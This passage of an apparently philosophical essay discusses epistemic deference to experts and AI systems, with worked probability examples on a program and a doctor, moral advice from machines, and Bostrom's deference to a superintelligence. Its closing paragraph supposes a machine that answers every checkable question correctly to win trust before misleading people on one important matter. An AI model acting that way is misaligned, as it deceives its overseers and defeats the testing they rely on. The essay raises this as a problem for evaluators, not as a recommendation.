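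Grundmann accepts that some people will still be led astray. In a community with no access to other opinions, it could be rational to believe the physician or the pastor. He also thinks it would be a mistake to reject every expert claim that seems absurd, because some are true. In the Monty Hall puzzle, for example, a prize is behind one of three doors. A player picks a door, and the host, who knows where the prize is, opens another that has nothing behind it. Switching to the remaining door raises the player's chance of winning from one in three to two in three, but about 85 per cent of people refuse to switch.

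Hexsel, in *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior*, sets out the argument that Grundmann and Jan Constantin gave for this narrower view in 2018. It concerns degrees of confidence:

1. Suppose a layperson gives some weight to evidence that the authority has already considered.
2. Her confidence will then differ from the authority's, at least slightly.
3. She has reason to think that the authority's confidence is more accurate than hers.
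4. So she would be choosing a level of confidence that she has reason to think is less accurate, which is irrational.

Step 3 is the weak point. The layperson has reason to think the authority is more accurate than she would be alone, but it doesn't follow that the authority is more accurate than a well-judged combination of their opinions. Even if both have seen the same evidence, either may have misread it, and her disagreement can be a sign that the authority has.

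Hexsel defends the argument for cases where the gap in competence is very large, as between a layperson and a scientist. He also rejects the idea that people should follow an authority except when they are certain it is wrong, because laypeople are often certain of things that are false. This is a good objection to relying on certainty, but it doesn't apply to a doctor who knows that the patient's age is wrong on the form.

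In *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert* (2021), Lackey added the case of a doctor who sexually assaults a patient while assuring her that the procedure is standard. Preemption seems to require the patient to believe him. Hexsel answers that an authority's *belief* preempts other reasons, and that this doctor doesn't believe what he tells her. The answer is sound but limited, because a patient can't always tell whether an expert is sincere. A similar doubt applies to a program that recommends its maker's drug. Tests of the program's accuracy on old cases may not reveal whether the maker has since adjusted it to increase sales.

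### When the program says yes and the doctor says no

The program and doctor from the earlier table can show how much the choice between the two views matters. Suppose half of the patients have the disease, and that each adviser is equally accurate about patients who have it and patients who don't. The program says yes and the doctor says no. Either the program is right and the doctor wrong, or the reverse:

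- program right, doctor wrong: 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27
- program wrong, doctor right: 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07

The probability that the patient has the disease is therefore 0.27 / 0.34, or about 0.79. If both answers had been yes, it would have been 0.63 / 0.66, or about 0.95.

The program's answer is still almost four times as likely to be right as the doctor's. If she only has to name the more likely diagnosis, she should follow the program, as preemption implies. But suppose the treatment is a dangerous operation, and operating needlessly would be nearly six times as bad as failing to operate on a patient who needs it. Surgeons should then operate only if the probability of disease is at least 0.85. The program's verdict alone would put the probability at 0.90, high enough to justify the operation, but the doctor's disagreement lowers it to 0.79, which is too low. The total evidence view is right about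 how confident she should be, and that confidence determines whether the patient has surgery.

A scoring rule can show which policy is more accurate overall. One common rule takes the gap between a person's confidence and the truth, and squares it. Someone who is 90 per cent confident in an answer gets a penalty of 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. The table compares three ways for the doctor to set her confidence in the program's answer:

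| The doctor's policy | Confidence when they disagree | Confidence when they agree | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopts the program's 90% every time | 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| Weighs both records correctly | 79% | 95% | 0.084 |
| Wrongly thinks she is also right 90% of the time | 50% | 99% | 0.114 |

Weighing both opinions is the most accurate policy by a small margin, and only if the doctor knows how good she is. If she overrates herself, she would do better to adopt the program's confidence and ignore her own opinion, a policy called preemption. Grundmann cites research by Justin Kruger and David Dunning which suggests that people who are bad at a task are also bad at recognising that they are bad at it. Preemption is therefore a sensible rule of thumb for someone who has never measured her own record.

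### Shared mistakes

The program and doctor may not make their mistakes independently. Both may rely on the same misleading blood test, for instance, or have learned from the same textbooks. Suppose they are as accurate as before but are both wrong about 60 patients in 1,000 instead of 30:

| | Independent mistakes | Partly shared mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 630 | 660 |
| Only the program right | 270 | 240 |
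| Only the doctor right | 70 | 40 |
| Both wrong | 30 | 60 |
| **Chance that the program is right when they disagree** | **79%** | **86%** |
| **Chance that they are right when they agree** | **95%** | **92%** |

Agreement between the doctor and the program now counts for less, because both may have made the same mistake. Disagreement also counts for less, because the doctor tends to go wrong where the program does and so is less likely to have spotted its mistake. When the program says yes and she says no, the probability of disease is now about 0.86, and the operation is justified after all.

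If the program and the doctor were both wrong about 75 patients, her opinion would make no difference to the probability that the program was right. If they never made the same mistake, they would be right every time they agreed, but the program would be right in only 75 per cent of their disagreements. To work out how much a doctor's disagreement matters, a hospital therefore needs to know how often both are wrong about the same patient, as well as how accurate each is. It can find this out by having doctors record their opinions before they see the program's.

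Independence matters even more when many people agree. In one of Grundmann's examples, an expert who is right 90 per cent of the time disagrees with 1,000 laypeople who are each right slightly more than half the time. If the laypeople reached the same answer independently, they outweigh the expert. If each is right 51 per cent of the time, 55 of them are enough. But 55 such people are very unlikely to all agree independently, so their complete agreement is a reason to suspect that they got their answer from the same source. It is reasonable to suspect this when several language models agree, too.

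### Lange's rule

Lange thinks that AI strengthens the standard objections to preemption, for three reasons. An AI system's success may lead users to assume that it has already considered everything they know. It may also be part of a larger automated system that shapes what they see and read, making them less likely to come across evidence against it. And an opaque system may return a verdict without reasons. Lange takes up an objection from Jäger and Katherine Dormandy that preemption cuts people off from the reasons behind their beliefs. A doctor who abandons her own reasons for an opaque verdict gets no other reasons to replace them.

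Lange adds that AI systems don't hesitate or show self-doubt, so users miss signs that would make them wary of a human expert. This is less true of language models, whose answers often include doubts and reasons. But those doubts are useful only if the answers that include them are wrong more often than the others, and users can't tell that from the wording.

Lange's alternative is a version of the total evidence view. The user should defer to a system that qualifies as an authority unless one of these conditions holds:

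- **Domain mismatch:** the question is outside the range on which someone has validated the system.
- **Signs of unreliability:** there is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making the same errors.
- **A conflicting authority:** a person or another AI system of comparable reliability disagrees.
- **New evidence:** the user has independent reasons that the system plausibly didn't consider.

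If any of them holds, she should withhold or reconsider her deference. For example, she might give the system the missing information and run it again, or weigh its conclusion against her own reasoning.

This is very close to Grundmann's narrower version of preemption, although Lange presents it as an alternative to preemption. If none of the conditions holds, the user adopts the system's verdict whatever she thought beforehand. Both philosophers would have a doctor defer to a program that has all her evidence, but would let her think again if its data left out the patient's rash.

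The rule is also less precise than the arithmetic. Suppose the doctor who is right 70 per cent of the time has no new evidence and no other reason to doubt the program. Under the rule she should defer, but it doesn't specify whether she should be 90 or 79 per cent confident, and the decision to operate depends on that. Lange could add that deferring to a verdict doesn't always mean being confident enough to act on it.

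Lange thinks the rule would help experts keep their skills, because they would have to stay alert for the four conditions. That seems optimistic, because if the conditions rarely hold, experts will mostly be deferring, which is when automation bias and loss of skill are most likely. Lange's case for human oversight is stronger. Someone has to notice when a system is being used outside its domain or without important evidence, and this is true whatever one's moral view about who should be in charge.

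### Can users apply the conditions?

Lange accepts that few current AI systems qualify as authorities and thinks narrow medical imaging programs come closest. The paper doesn't test whether people can tell when the four conditions hold, and some conditions are much easier to recognise than others.

A doctor can check whether a case falls outside a program's domain if the program's makers have stated that domain. They might state on a label, for example, that nobody has validated the program on children. General-purpose language models rarely come with such a label.

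One person can't easily tell when a program is unreliable. Suppose a program's accuracy falls from 90 per cent to 80 per cent. A doctor who learns how 20 of its diagnoses turned out can expect four mistakes instead of two. But a program that is still 90 per cent accurate makes four or more mistakes in 20 cases about 13 per cent of the time, and one that has fallen to 80 per cent makes two or fewer about 21 per cent of the time. The doctor could easily lose faith in a good program or keep trusting a bad one. A hospital that followed up 1,000 diagnoses would expect about 200 mistakes instead of 100, and could hardly miss the difference.

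Users can now find a conflicting authority too easily. If someone puts the same yes-or-no question to five AI systems, each right 90 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent, at least one will disagree with the others about 41 per cent of the time. A user who withheld deference whenever this happened would often ignore a verdict that four good systems supported. She would do better to count how many systems are on each side, allowing for shared mistakes. Lange also doesn't say how close in reliability two sources must be to count as comparable. Jäger (2022), in a survey also called *Epistemic Authority*, suggests that we wouldn't normally treat someone who is right 80 per cent of the time as an authority for someone who is right 78 per cent of the time.

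New evidence is the condition a doctor can most easily recognise, if it is a definite fact such as an allergy missing from the record. A general impression that the patient looks ill is harder to judge, because she may not know whether his pulse and blood pressure have already given the program the same information. With a language model, she can add the observation, without her interpretation of it, and ask again.

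People can also apply a sensible condition too strictly, as Chanda's doctors did with answers that lacked supporting citations. A user of Lange's rule could make the same mistake by treating every small doubt as a reason not to defer.

### Moral advice

Suppose a program recommends that doctors stop treating a frail woman who can no longer speak for herself. Many people who would accept a diagnosis from the program would not accept this recommendation, even if they thought its moral judgement was better than theirs.

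One reason is that nobody can easily find out whether it *is* better. Lackey quotes the philosopher Sarah McGrath, who argues that we identify experts most easily when we have an independent and uncontroversial check on who is right. No laboratory result will show whether stopping treatment was right, and the people doctors might ask disagree with one another. So there is no agreed track record on which to base the track-record argument.

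Another reason comes from the philosopher Alison Hills, who argued in 2009 that morality requires understanding as well as true beliefs. People should grasp why an act is right or wrong, so that they can explain it and apply the same reasons to new cases. A doctor who stops treatment only because the program recommended it has little to tell the woman's family, and can't judge whether the next patient is relevantly similar. Zagzebski agrees that nobody can acquire moral understanding just by taking someone's word for it. But she thinks authority can justify a moral *belief* in the same way as any other belief.

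There is a good case for sometimes taking moral advice without fully understanding the reasons for it. Lackey quotes Paulina Sliwa, who points out that someone who worries that her moral judgement is biased can't fix it by thinking harder, because the bias may affect that thinking too. For example, a doctor whose intensive care unit is short of beds may find the reasons for stopping treatment more persuasive than she should, and might do better to accept the advice of someone who doesn't need the bed. A program could help in the same way, as long as the hospital hadn't designed it to free up beds.

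The question about the frail woman is also partly factual. The doctors need to know how likely she is to recover and what she would have wanted. A program could predict both, and researchers could test it on patients whose recovery they can follow or who can still state their wishes. Doctors could then rely on its predictions and still make the value judgements themselves.

In *The Artificial Moral Advisor* (2018), Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu proposed an artificial adviser that would start from the user's own moral principles, gather the relevant facts and recommend the option that fits those principles best. Someone who cared about both animal welfare and the climate, for example, could ask it what to buy and get advice based on far more information about farming than she has. It would also be more consistent than a tired or self-interested person.

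Basing the advice on the user's own principles answers the complaint that a machine would impose its values on people. It doesn't help someone with bad values, since a cruel person would get consistent advice on how to act cruelly. The designers could prevent this by limiting which principles the adviser accepts, but they would then be making some moral judgements for the user.

Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers objected in 2020 that such an adviser would leave its user too passive. They proposed a "Socratic" assistant that would ask her questions, point out gaps in her reasoning and supply facts, but let her draw the conclusion. Such an assistant is better for developing moral understanding but less useful in an emergency. It may also not help with Sliwa's problem, because a biased person can reason her way to the conclusion she wanted.

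A system can also influence people's moral judgements without their noticing. In 2023 Sebastian Krügel and colleagues showed people advice from ChatGPT about whether to sacrifice one person to save five. The advice was inconsistent, and people's judgements tended to follow whichever advice they read, even when they knew it came from a chatbot. Most said they would have judged the same way without the advice.

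Lackey proposes to deal with the lack of a check by judging experts on their qualities as advisers. A patient may not know whether a hospital's ethics consultant is right, but can tell whether the consultant explains things clearly, listens well and takes objections seriously. This is reasonable for human consultants, who usually need some knowledge of a subject to explain it well, but it works less well for language models, which can produce clear and patient answers on almost anything. In a 2025 study by Danica Dillion and colleagues, Americans rated GPT-4o's advice on moral problems from the *New York Times* column "The Ethicist" as slightly more moral, trustworthy and thoughtful than the columnist's. The result shows that people liked the model's advice, but an adviser could get the same ratings by telling people what they already believed.

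### Deferring to a superintelligence

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered a machine far better than people at almost every kind of thinking. His principle of epistemic deference, as the EA Forum's *Principle of epistemic deference* summarises it, is that a superintelligence's beliefs are more likely to be true than ours, so humanity should defer to its opinion whenever feasible. The principle is a rule of thumb that allows exceptions.

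Bostrom applied it to ethics as well as science. People have been confidently wrong about moral questions in the past and are probably wrong about some now. Giving a powerful machine a fixed list of today's values might make those mistakes permanent. Bostrom therefore suggested giving the machine a more abstract standard, such as what people would want if they were better informed and thought more clearly, and letting it work out what that requires. Moor held that computers should never decide our basic values. The two positions partly overlap, since people would still choose the standard under Bostrom's proposal, though they might not recognise the values the machine derived from it.

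A machine can be more reliable than people and still not be reliable enough to believe. Keren imagines a student, Al, who is very likely to be wrong about some question, and another, Sue, who is only slightly less likely to be wrong. Al shouldn't believe Sue just because she is more reliable. Similarly, if people are right about a certain kind of moral question 5 per cent of the time and a superintelligence is right 20 per cent of the time, people should suspend judgement about its answers. They might still have reason to act on its advice if they had to choose immediately and had nothing better.

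People could test the machine on questions whose answers they can check, for example by waiting to see whether its forecasts came true or by having a simple program check its mathematical proofs line by line. If it answered 1,000 such questions without a mistake, they could be 95 per cent confident that its error rate on questions of that kind was below about 0.3 per cent. They would know much less about its error rate on questions they can't check, including most moral questions. Asking a second superintelligence would help only if the two didn't make the same mistakes.

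These tests also assume that the machine reports what it believes. Hexsel replied to Lackey that an authority's words have no special force if they don't express its beliefs, and it is hard to tell whether a machine much cleverer than its examiners is expressing its beliefs. A machine that wanted to mislead people about one important matter would have good reason to answer every checkable question correctly until then. An honest machine would have the same perfect record, so people couldn't tell from the record which kind they had. They would need other evidence, perhaps from studying how the machine works inside, and would have to interpret it without relying on the machine to explain it.
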